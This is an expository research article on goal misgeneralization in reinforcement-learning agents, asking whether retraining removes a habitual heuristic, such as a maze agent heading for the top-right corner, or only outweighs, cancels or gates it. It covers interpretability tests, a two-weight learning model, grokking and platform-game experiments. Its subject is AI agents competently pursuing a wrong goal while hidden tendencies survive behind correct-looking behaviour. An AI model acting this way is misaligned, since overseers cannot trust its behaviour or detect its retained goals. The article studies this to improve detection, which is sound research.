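# Whether decorrelating training removes an agent's habitual heuristic or only outweighs it

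## The question, and what would count as an answer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward based on the outcome, and changes so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. An agent that always finds its reward in one place can learn to go to that place instead of to the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated a simple case of this in a video game where a mouse runs through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. They trained the mouse on computer-generated mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner.

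Further training usually corrects the habit if the corner no longer predicts where the cheese is. But we can't tell from the corrected behaviour whether the pull toward the corner has disappeared from the mouse's neural network or is still there and outweighed by something stronger. The difference matters because a pull that is only outweighed may send the mouse to the corner again in mazes unlike those used for retraining.

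### How the habit forms

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the maze game as part of a set of test games. The game's mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. The mouse's moves come from a policy network, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each possible action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe one that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Its input is a 64×64 colour image of the maze, and its output is five probabilities: up, right, down, left and do nothing. It has 15 image-processing layers with 3.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Activations are the numbers the layers compute while processing one image, and they are arranged in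 parallel grids called channels.

Policy-gradient training lets the agent play, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that should raise the expected reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a formula for that direction, which in simpler notation is

$$\nabla R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log p_w(a_t \mid o_t)\; G_t\Big]$$

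Here *w* stands for the parameters and *R(w)* for the expected reward. At step *t*, the network observed *o* and took action *a*, to which it had given probability *p*, and *G* is the reward it collected from that step on. An action becomes more probable if much reward follows it, but gets no such boost if none does.

The formula includes actions and rewards, but not why the network chose an action. As long as the cheese is in the corner, a step toward the corner is also a step toward the cheese. Training therefore strengthens whatever made the step likely, whether that was a response to seeing the cheese or just a bias toward moving up and right.

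Langosco and colleagues call the outcome goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent still acts competently in situations unlike those of training but pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that got stuck against walls in new mazes would show a loss of capability instead. Under their formal definition, the agent gets low reward in the new environment, but its paths look more like those of something pursuing a goal than those of a program without one. They say this requires training varied enough to teach real skill, and some stand-in for the goal that matches it in training but differs from it later.

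A heuristic here is a learned tendency to do something that used to lead to reward, such as heading for the top-right corner, whether or not the reward is there. In a disagreement episode, the heuristic and the intended goal require different actions. In the maze, such an episode includes a fork, which Mini and colleagues call a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Decorrelating training is training on episodes in which following the heuristic no longer reliably leads to the reward.

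### Four possible results inside the network

In an example decision square, the corner is upward and the cheese is to the right. The network adds up a score for each action and turns the difference between scores into probabilities. If "up" and "right" are the only actions, a 3-point lead gives "right" a probability of about 95%. Decorrelating training can produce that lead in four ways.

The heuristic may be *removed*. In that case, no part of the network still computes a push toward the corner, and the cheese alone contributes 3 points. Without cheese in the maze, this mouse is no more drawn to the corner than a mouse that never trained with cheese there.

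The heuristic may be *outweighed*. The corner still contributes 2 points for "up", but the cheese now contributes 5 for "right". If the cheese is at the far end of a large maze, so that its contribution drops to 1 point, the mouse goes to the corner.

The heuristic may be *cancelled*. The network still computes the 2 points for "up", but a later component subtracts them, and the cheese contributes 3. If the later component subtracts too little in an unfamiliar maze, some of the 2 points still count toward "up".

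Or it may be *gated*, meaning the push is available but takes effect only in some contexts. Suppose every maze in the retraining had grey walls, and the network learned to block the push whenever the walls are grey. The cheese wins by 3 points in all of those mazes, but in a maze with green walls the mouse runs to the corner as before.

A heuristic that is outweighed, cancelled or gated is *retained*. At the square described, all four networks give the same 95% probability. Where cheese and corner both lie upward, the network with the outweighed heuristic would favour going up by 7 points and the others by 3, but the most likely action would be the same. If its cheese push were 1 point at such squares, the probabilities would be equal too. All four networks can therefore play every training maze identically and earn the same rewards, so more play in those mazes will not distinguish them.

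Most of this division has a precedent in work on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed that fine-tuning against an unwanted capability could delete it, add a minimal change on top such as a negation, or amplify a competing capability. These three possibilities correspond to removed, cancelled and outweighed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found something close to cancellation in ordinary language models. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Of 81 downstream components, 52 opposed those neurons in proportion to the strength of their signal, even when the model was left unaltered. A closed gate can be as simple as a threshold.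 In the small networks of *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a suppressed signal stayed below the level at which a unit responds, and restoring a single parameter brought part of it back.

Real networks need not fall cleanly under one heading. Training may weaken a push by half and outweigh the rest.

### Five tests

The simplest test is to watch the agent in unfamiliar mazes. The other four require access to the network. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. *Ablation* sets a component's output to zero or a neutral value to show what the component contributes. A *steering vector* is the difference between two sets of activations, such as those with and without cheese in the maze. Researchers add it to or subtract it from later computations. A *relearning test* trains the network on the old behaviour again and compares its learning speed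 with that of a control network that never had the behaviour.

| Test | Removed | Outweighed | Cancelled | Gated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar mazes | No pull to the corner anywhere | Corner wins where cheese is distant or missing | Some pull to the corner where the subtraction misfires | Corner wins where the context opens the gate | Covers only the mazes tried |
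| Probe for the corner push | Same score as the control network | Readable all the way to the output | Readable before the subtraction, faint after it | Readable before the gate; after it, only in some contexts | Can read information the network does not use |
| Ablation | Nothing to ablate | Without the push, the mouse is surer of the cheese | Without the subtraction, the mouse is less sure of the cheese | Without the push, no change while the gate is closed | Other components can hide the effect |
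| Steering: subtract the "cheese" vector | Mouse has no favourite place | Mouse heads for the corner | Mouse has no favourite place | Corner only where the gate is open | Can produce behaviour by routes the network does not normally use |
| Relearning the corner habit | No faster than the control | Faster | Faster | Faster | Shared skills also speed it up |

No row separates all four results. Subtracting the cheese vector, for instance, exposes an outweighed heuristic and misses a cancelled one.

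Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether such tests can detect a retained tendency at all, using language models whose inner state was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving some of the answers while freezing the lower layers, so that the facts had to survive there. The comparison was a model that never learned those facts. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell the two apart and 1 means that it always can, tests of behaviour scored 0.51 to 0.58. Probes, relearning and a method that reads the middle layers as though they were the output scored between 0.65 and 1.00. The result supports looking inside the model, although a stored fact is not a tendency to act, and freezing the lower layers is only one way of hiding something.

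Behaviour can still reveal more than which action the agent chose. For one model, GPT-2 Small, Kaleem's version that was never taught the correct city gave it an average log-probability of −9.0. The versions trained to withhold the city gave it between −28 and −46, far lower than ignorance would explain. If a retrained mouse avoided the corner more strongly than a mouse without the habit, that would also point to active suppression.

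A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units that compute *i + j*, *i + j + k* and *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so a probe can read the first and third units perfectly even though neither affects the answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. That mistake is especially easy to make in the maze, since any competent mouse may represent where it stands relative to the corner. A probe therefore has to target the push, and its score means little unless it is compared with the score of a control network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes the stricter test of erasing the information that the probe found and seeing whether behaviour changes.

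Erasure, like any ablation, is easier to interpret when behaviour changes than when it doesn't. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the erased information was unused, because redundant copies or other pathways may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute such repair to components that were already opposing the ablated one and then have less to oppose. On that account, if a heuristic is cancelled by a subtraction that scales with its push, ablating the push also shrinks the subtraction. The mouse then behaves as before, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that there was no push.

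Steering has the opposite bias and can make a tendency seem more available than it is. Barez and colleagues note that a vector may alter several things at once, act through unintended pathways, or work on some inputs and fail on others. If adding a vector sends the mouse to the corner, the later layers can act on such a signal, but the retrained network may never generate one. Subtraction is better evidence on this point, but it can also be uninformative. In the maze agent, subtracting a "top-right" vector did not make the mouse any less likely to go there.

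Fast relearning shows that something useful for the old behaviour has survived, but much of that may be general skill. A mouse that can already find its way through mazes will pick up a corner habit sooner than an untrained network, even if it never had the habit before. The control therefore has to be an equally practised mouse that trained from the start with cheese in random places. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) makes a strict comparison of this kind. In every run, associations that the model had once learned came back faster than never-learned ones with matched exposure. An additional control that had practised the same questions with wrong answers showed no such advantage, so practice at answering did not explain the gain. The maze equivalent of that control would be a mouse that first learned to head for the bottom-left corner.

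Slow relearning is ambiguous as well, since a strongly suppressed tendency has further to climb before it shows.

Kaleem applied the tests to two standard methods for making language models forget, and the results conflicted. Probes scored no higher on the treated models than on a control model that had never learned the facts, but the treated models relearned the facts much faster than the control learned them. A probe score at the control's level is therefore weak evidence of removal unless relearning is also slow.

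### Mixed and sequential training

Experimenters can break the link between corner and cheese from the first episode or only after the heuristic has formed. Mixed training includes disagreement episodes from the start. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this design in a maze game, where the cheese goes to a random square with a set probability α and to the top-left corner otherwise. The share of disagreement episodes is somewhat below α, because a random square can be the corner or lie on the way to it. Langosco and colleagues also used mixed training when they varied how often the reward was away from its usual place.

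A mouse that ends mixed training without a corner habit may never have had one, or may have formed one early on. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. Only in a third phase did it go straight to the cheese. The corner heuristic formed even though the cheese was often elsewhere throughout training, and a better strategy later overtook it. The final behaviour doesn't show that history, so a study of mixed training needs copies of the network saved during training.

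In sequential training, the heuristic earns reward in the first phase but not in the second, so the experimenter can confirm that the agent has the heuristic before testing whether the second phase removes it. Whether it is removed may depend on how long the second phase lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then continued with text that used only some of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the dropped rules, but their internal representation of those rules stayed nearly intact and decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Testing the same network soon after its behaviour changed and again much later could therefore give opposite results.

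The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined had no such second phase. The cheese was still being placed within the top-right 5×5 squares when training ended, so their findings describe a heuristic before any attempt to train it away.

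## What learning theory predicts

Retraining can either remove a heuristic or only outweigh it, even in a model with just two adjustable numbers, one for the cheese and one for the corner. If the corner number is split in two, cancellation can also arise. These calculations are illustrations, not published results, and they omit much of what happens in a real network.

### Two weights

Suppose each maze has a single fork, and the mouse takes one of two branches. The cheese adds $w_c$ to the score of the branch that leads to it, and the heuristic adds $w_h$ to the score of the branch that leads to the corner. If the cheese and the corner lie along the same branch, the difference between the correct branch's score and the other's is $a = w_c + w_h$. In a disagreement episode, the difference is $b = w_c - w_h$, which is negative as long as the heuristic is stronger. This difference is called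 a logit, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts it into the probability that the mouse takes the correct branch.

Training lowers the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct turn. If a share $q$ of the episodes are disagreement episodes, the average loss is

$$L = (1-q)\log(1+e^{-a}) + q\log(1+e^{-b})$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training that goes downhill on this loss in infinitely small steps. It changes the weights at the rates

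$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = (1-q)\,\sigma(-a) + q\,\sigma(-b), \qquad \frac{dw_h}{dt} = (1-q)\,\sigma(-a) - q\,\sigma(-b)$$

Here $\sigma(-a)$ and $\sigma(-b)$ are the probabilities of a wrong turn in agreement and disagreement episodes. Every episode pushes the cheese weight up. Agreement episodes also push the heuristic up, while disagreement episodes push it down. Each push is proportional to how common the episodes are and how often the mouse still gets them wrong. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

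$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2(1-q)\,\sigma(-a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2q\,\sigma(-b)$$

Each equation now has only one unknown. Integrating the second gives $b + e^b = b_0 + e^{b_0} + 2qt$, where $b_0$ is the starting value. The solution for $a$ is the same with $1-q$ in place of $q$. The heuristic's weight is $w_h = (a-b)/2$.

Suppose the mouse begins retraining with $w_c = 1$ and $w_h = 3$, so that it turns correctly in 98% of agreement episodes but only 12% of disagreement episodes. The table shows its progress for $q = 1/2$, where the corner gives no information about where the cheese is, and for $q = 0.02$, where the corner still indicates the correct turn 98% of the time. Time is in arbitrary units.

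| Correct turns in disagreement episodes | Time, q = 1/2 | $w_c$ | $w_h$ | Time, q = 0.02 | $w_c$ | $w_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 25 | 3.69 | 0.68 | 625 | 5.08 | 2.07 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.79 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 6.52 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 6.93 | 0.03 | 25,000 | 8.85 | 1.95 |

With $q = 1/2$, the correct turn becomes the more likely one at about $t = 2.9$, when both weights are near 2.0, so two thirds of the heuristic remains when the behaviour changes. The rest fades increasingly slowly because the mouse makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Late in training $w_h$ is roughly $30/t$, so each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training. A maze without cheese would reveal the remaining heuristic, because the mouse would head for the corner with probability $\sigma(w_h)$, which is 66% at $t = 25$, 56% at $t = 100$ and 51%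 at $t = 1{,}000$. In this model, full decorrelation removes the heuristic, but long after the behaviour looks right.

With $q = 0.02$ the heuristic stops shrinking. Agreement episodes are 49 times as common as disagreement episodes, so the two pushes on $w_h$ balance once mistakes are 49 times as frequent in disagreement episodes. In general,

$$w_h \to \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

which is 1.95 for $q = 0.02$, while $w_c$ keeps growing. When the mouse reaches 95%, the cheese contributes about 5 points and the corner about 2, as in the earlier example of an outweighed heuristic. Without cheese, the mouse still heads for the corner about 88% of the time, however long training lasts.

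This limit doesn't depend on the starting weights. In this model, mixed and sequential training with the same $q$ therefore end with the same heuristic, and even a mouse that began without the habit would acquire it. If $q$ is above 1/2, the limit is negative. At $q = 0.9$ it is −1.1, and the mouse avoids the corner. Avoidance can therefore result from how rarely the cheese was there, without active suppression.

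Placing the cheese at random may not bring $q$ all the way to 1/2. In the mazes that Mini and colleagues studied, the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, so most of the maze lies above it or to its right. A bias toward going up and right could still be rewarded slightly more than half the time.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same model, with one feature that always matches the correct answer and another that matches it with probability $p$. They note that the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches as training time goes to infinity, does not use the unreliable feature, but a classifier trained for a finite time can still rely on it. This fits the table. At $q = 0.02$, the ratio of $w_h$ to $w_c$ falls from 0.41 to 0.22 and continues toward zero because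 $w_c$ grows without limit. The heuristic keeps its remaining absolute strength, which determines what the agent does when the cheese is missing.

The problem is worse with richer inputs. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier on many features of handwritten digits plus one "background colour" feature, even the max-margin classifier depended on the colour. The more closely the colour had matched the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was when they reversed the match.

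Evidence also suggests that networks keep a partly useful feature after learning a better one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of plus and minus ones. A complicated pattern always determined the right answer, and a simpler pattern usually agreed with it. Separate groups of neurons learned the two patterns. After a network had mastered the complicated pattern, the neurons for the simple one remained, and their connections to the output stayed stable, especially when the two patterns agreed very often. The formula also gives a larger remaining heuristic when agreement is more frequent: 1.1 for agreement in 90% of episodes and 2.3 for 99%.

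### How an early heuristic slows its replacement

The two-weight model also shows why it matters which habit the mouse learns first. While the cheese is always in the corner, $w_c$ grows at the rate $\sigma(-a)$. With $w_c = 1$ and no heuristic, that rate is 0.27. With a heuristic weight of 3, it is 0.018, about fifteen times lower, because the mouse gets nearly every turn right and has little error left to learn from about the cheese.

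*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation: in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the most frequent features slow the learning of the rarest ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the data lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. In symbols,

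$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ is the final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when training couples two features of unequal strength. The proof covers two-way classification by extremely wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters.

In an experiment in the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one version, it needed both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a small margin, was enough to make the network rely almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, the Adam optimiser and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters, didn't change this.

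Decorrelating training addresses the cause, because the heuristic now produces errors. At the start of retraining with $q = 1/2$, the push on $w_c$ is 0.45, more than the 0.27 it would be without any heuristic. With $q = 0.02$, it is only 0.035. A few disagreement episodes are enough to correct the behaviour eventually, but the heuristic still slows the learning of its replacement. Qiu and colleagues found a similar threshold in their networks. The strength of the correlation had little effect on how fast the networks learned the complicated pattern until it passed a certain level, after which the learning time rose steeply. Even with 99% agreement, though, the networks eventually learned the pattern perfectly.

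The remedy in *Gradient Starvation* is to penalise large logits instead of large weights. In the two-weight model, this would remove the heuristic for any $q$ above zero, because the balance between loss and penalty is the same in every episode and the difference between $a$ and $b$ disappears. Partial decorrelation therefore leaves a heuristic because the loss keeps rewarding greater confidence, and a different training objective can change the result.

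### Learning from reward

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The agents learned from rewards and were never shown the correct turn. PPO scales each update by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the agent expected.

Suppose the correct turn earns 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and the mouse turns correctly with probability $p$. It should expect a reward of $p$, so the correct turn has an advantage of $1-p$ and the wrong turn an advantage of $-p$. Multiplying each advantage by the probability of the turn and by the derivative of its log-probability gives the average push on the logit:

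$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,(-p)\,(-p) = p(1-p)$$

The logistic loss gives a push of $1-p$. The additional factor $p$ is there because the mouse must try the correct turn to find out that it is rewarded.

This makes a strong habit much harder to overcome. With $q = 1/2$, a mouse that starts 2 points behind in disagreement episodes reaches even odds at about $t = 11$, compared with 2.9 under the logistic loss. If it starts 6 points behind, it reaches even odds at about $t = 415$ instead of 7. OpenAI's documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the general problem. Policies typically become less random as they exploit rewards they have already found, and this can trap them in a local optimum.

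As the mouse succeeds more often, the advantage of a correct turn shrinks. At 99% success, it does only 0.01 better than expected. In the idealized mathematics, the small updates that result still add up, and $w_h$ keeps falling. But a real run has a limited length and learns from samples. When wrong turns are rare, many batches contain none in disagreement episodes, and those batches carry almost no information about the remaining heuristic. Any of the heuristic left when training ends stays in the network.

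The advantage may be small from the start if the mouse can correct its mistakes. Langosco and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step. A mouse that walks ten steps down the wrong branch and ten steps back still gets the cheese and loses only 2% of the discounted reward. The pressure against the wrong turn is then about fifty times weaker than if the mouse had missed the cheese entirely.

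Advantage normalisation, a common feature of training software, weakens this argument. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, normalises advantages by default in its PPO code (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*), so small advantages can still produce sizeable updates. This helps if the batch contains informative mistakes, but otherwise it mostly amplifies errors in the agent's expectations.

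Langosco and colleagues also gave their agents a small bonus (coefficient 0.01) for keeping their choices random. In the two-weight model, this bonus pushes towards removing the heuristic. If the correct turn is worth $\Delta$ more than the wrong one, the push on a logit $x$ becomes $p(1-p)(\Delta - 0.01x)$, which is zero at $x = 100\Delta$. This resting point is the same for agreement and disagreement episodes, and their logits are equal only when $w_h = 0$, so the heuristic's weight is zero there even if disagreement episodes are rare. For $\Delta = 1$ the resting point is a logit of 100, which no training run would reach. For the twenty-step detour, with the cheese worth 1, it is a logit of 2, which training could reach given enough time.

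Vanishing advantage is therefore a good reason to expect slow removal, but it does not guarantee that a heuristic survives.

### Corrections elsewhere in the network

So far, the only way to reduce the heuristic has been to reduce $w_h$ itself. A deep network can also cancel the original push with an opposing component. To represent this, let $w_h = u - v$, where $u$ is the original push and $v$ is the opposing component. At the start of retraining, $u = 3$ and $v = 0$.

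Whenever training reduces $w_h$, it lowers $u$ and raises $v$ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 3. With $q = 1/2$, training brings their difference to zero, which leaves both at about 1.5. The mouse then has no net preference for the corner, but half of the original push remains. Ablating $v$ restores a push of 1.5 points, which sends the mouse toward the corner 82% of the time in a maze without cheese. In a maze with cheese, the mouse would prefer the corner only where the cheese contributes less than 1.5 points.

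The push itself has to change less when more parts of the network can oppose it. If nine components like $v$ share the correction equally with $u$, each grows to 0.3 and $u$ falls only to 2.7. If $u$ sits in a layer that isn't updated during retraining, it stays at 3.

Gating would protect the push even better. While a gate is fully closed, the push has no effect on the output, so the loss produces no gradient to change it.

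Weight decay gives the network a reason to clear out such leftovers. It shrinks every parameter at a rate $\lambda$ times its current size, so that

$$\frac{d(u+v)}{dt} = -\lambda(u+v), \qquad u+v = 3e^{-\lambda t}$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, the sum halves about every 69 units of time and falls to 1% of its original size by $t = 460$. Training also keeps the difference near zero, so both components disappear. The heuristic is therefore first cancelled and then removed, with no change in behaviour.

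Weight decay does much less against a heuristic that is still useful. In the original two-weight model with $q = 0.02$, a decay rate of 0.001 leaves $w_h$ at 1.6, not far below the 1.95 it would reach without decay. It also stops the cheese weight from growing beyond 4.2. The corner heuristic therefore keeps a fixed share of the influence, whereas without decay its share would keep shrinking.

Nothing else in the example changes $u + v$. Even noise from small batches leaves the sum unchanged, because any gradient that lowers $u$ raises $v$ by the same amount. This holds less neatly in larger networks. Luo and colleagues found that noise alone eventually eroded suppressed representations in their language models, and that sufficiently strong weight decay eroded them sooner.

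These calculations assume that the network already detects the cheese and the corner perfectly and only has to adjust the weight it gives each one. A real network has to learn both detectors from pixels, and the detectors may share parameters. Its policy also determines which mazes it explores, so $q$ can change as it learns.

The optimiser matters too. Langosco and colleagues used Adam, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradient. That would shorten the slow tail in the table, since updates need not shrink as errors become rare. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent on the kind of data that Qiu and colleagues designed. The networks trained with Adam learned the reliable pattern better and carried less information about the misleading one. Gradient flow may therefore overstate how much of the heuristic survived in the maze agents.

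### The clean-up phase in grokking

The best-known case of a network discarding an old solution comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count restarts at 0 after 112. Training used 30% of the possible pairs and a strong weight decay of 1. The networks soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data.

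By the end of training, the main network studied had learned a method that works for any pair of numbers. It represents the numbers as rotations around a circle and adds the rotations, using only five frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could test the two solutions separately. They removed the five frequencies to measure how well the network could still answer the training pairs from memory, and kept only those five to measure how well the general method worked alone.

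The network memorised the training pairs until pass 1,400. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the general method formed, and the answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on it. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low throughout and jumped only in a third phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, when the total size of the weights fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this phase cleanup and conclude that weight decay removed the memorised answers. In the finished network, deleting everything outside the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the deleted part had been raising the loss on balance. When they instead removed the directions that carry the general method, the network did worse than random guessing. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

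The same account fits other tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks that learned operations on mathematical groups lost their memorised solutions under weight decay, after a much longer middle phase that lasted until pass 87,000. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay favours a general method because, with enough training data, it needs smaller weights than memorisation to give equally confident answers.

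That reason may not carry over to a corner habit. Memorising thousands of answers takes a lot of weight, but a bias toward going up and right could take very little, perhaps less than finding the cheese. In another respect, decorrelating training favours removal more, because the heuristic causes mistakes that the loss penalises directly. Memorised answers are correct on the training pairs, so only weight decay works against them. The mouse's heuristic is most like memorised answers once the network has cancelled or gated it, because the loss doesn't penalise it then either.

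Later work supports the role of weight decay but makes cleanup look less dependable. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the weight decay cut the time to generalisation by a little over a third, while doubling the amount of data cut it by about three quarters. A sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1 separated the configurations that grokked from those that did not.

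More weight decay isn't always better. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that with a weight decay of 20, networks first learned the task and then lost it, ending at chance on both training and test examples. Longer training can also do damage. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), accuracy on new examples fell substantially long after the networks had grokked, and one of the networks also memorised particular training examples as its accuracy collapsed.

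It is also unclear how many of these sudden improvements involve a clean-up. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) produced a similar delayed jump in a linear network that could not memorise its training data, and suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. A late jump in performance therefore does not by itself show that an old solution has gone. Nanda and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they tested the old and new solutions separately inside the network.

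The maze agents probably trained without weight decay. Langosco and colleagues list their training settings in detail, including a learning rate of 0.0005 and 200 million time steps, but not weight decay. Mini and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the training, and it is also absent from the description of *train procgen pytorch*, the codebase on which Langosco and colleagues built theirs. In PyTorch, the library they used, Adam applies no weight decay by default. This isn't proof, because the list of settings may be incomplete. But if the agents had no weight decay and were retrained with the same settings, little except noise would weaken a heuristic that the network had learned to cancel.

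## What agents do when the old goal stops paying

In the two-weight model, even rare disagreement episodes eventually correct the agent's behaviour but leave part of the heuristic in place. Experiments with game-playing agents confirm that a small share of such episodes can be enough to correct behaviour, though in some games a normal training run needed many more. Most of these experiments record only whether the agent reached the reward, so they provide less evidence about what remains of the heuristic.

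### Random coins in a platform game

CoinRun is a platform game from the same set as the maze game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

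To find out whether the agents had learned to run right or to run to the wall, the researchers let an agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, made its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

One network had therefore learned two different heuristics, and the critic's heuristic could slow retraining. PPO evaluates each action against the critic's predictions. If those predictions rise as the agent approaches the wall, steps toward the wall can score as progress even when the coin is elsewhere. The policy may then keep its heuristic until the critic loses its own.

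In the mixed-training experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with a different share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck on levels like those used for training. On levels with randomly placed coins, they counted an agent as pursuing the wrong goal if it reached the end without the coin. Randomising the coin in just 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to pursue the wrong goal, and more randomisation reduced this failure further.

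A randomly placed coin doesn't always create a disagreement episode, since it may lie on the agent's path to the right. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Because of such accidents, the share of disagreement episodes behind the 2% result was below 2%.

The comparison with an invisible coin also showed that even the agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it less often than an agent blind to it would have. They probably already had a weak tendency to go for the coin, which retraining could strengthen, much as the mouse in the two-weight model begins retraining with a cheese weight of 1.

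The improvement at 2% doesn't show that the agents had lost their tendency to run right, because the two-weight model also chooses correctly with 2% disagreement episodes while keeping a heuristic of about 2 points. Levels without a coin would be a better test, but only if the agent started in the middle. An agent that starts at the left edge has to go right to look for a coin, whether or not it has the heuristic. The experiment didn't include such levels.

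### Cheese that stays near the corner

In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues weakened the correlation in another way, by placing the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

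This looks inconsistent with the CoinRun result, since even a small region puts the cheese away from the exact corner in most mazes. The difference may come from where the heuristic fails. A randomised coin could be anywhere in the level, so a few levels were enough to expose the agent to complete failures of running right. Cheese in a small region is always near the corner, so heading up and right fails only near the end of the route. A mouse can earn almost the full reward by going toward the corner first and looking for the cheese once it is close.

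Decorrelating training can thus include many episodes where the heuristic and the goal disagree and still not cover the situations where the heuristic would do the most harm. This mouse, for example, has never had to choose between the top-right corner and cheese in the bottom right. Its scores also don't show how much the corner and the cheese each influence its choices, which Mini and colleagues later studied with regressions on 13 maze networks.

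### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested much smaller shares (α) of randomised levels, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Besides the game with cheese in the top-left corner, the researchers built two others. In one, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching either ends the episode. In the other, the mouse is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key makes sense. The disagreement levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wastes time.

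Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, needed a share of unusual levels (α) of about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. With smaller shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels, but on the unusual ones they competently went for the corner, the dish or the keys.

The 10% threshold is well above the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun, but the games and training settings differ. The learning rate was a tenth of that used by Langosco and colleagues, and the bonus for random choices was also a tenth of theirs in the corner and dish games. The smaller bonus can't fully explain the higher threshold, because the key game used the same bonus as CoinRun and trained for twice as many steps, 400 million.

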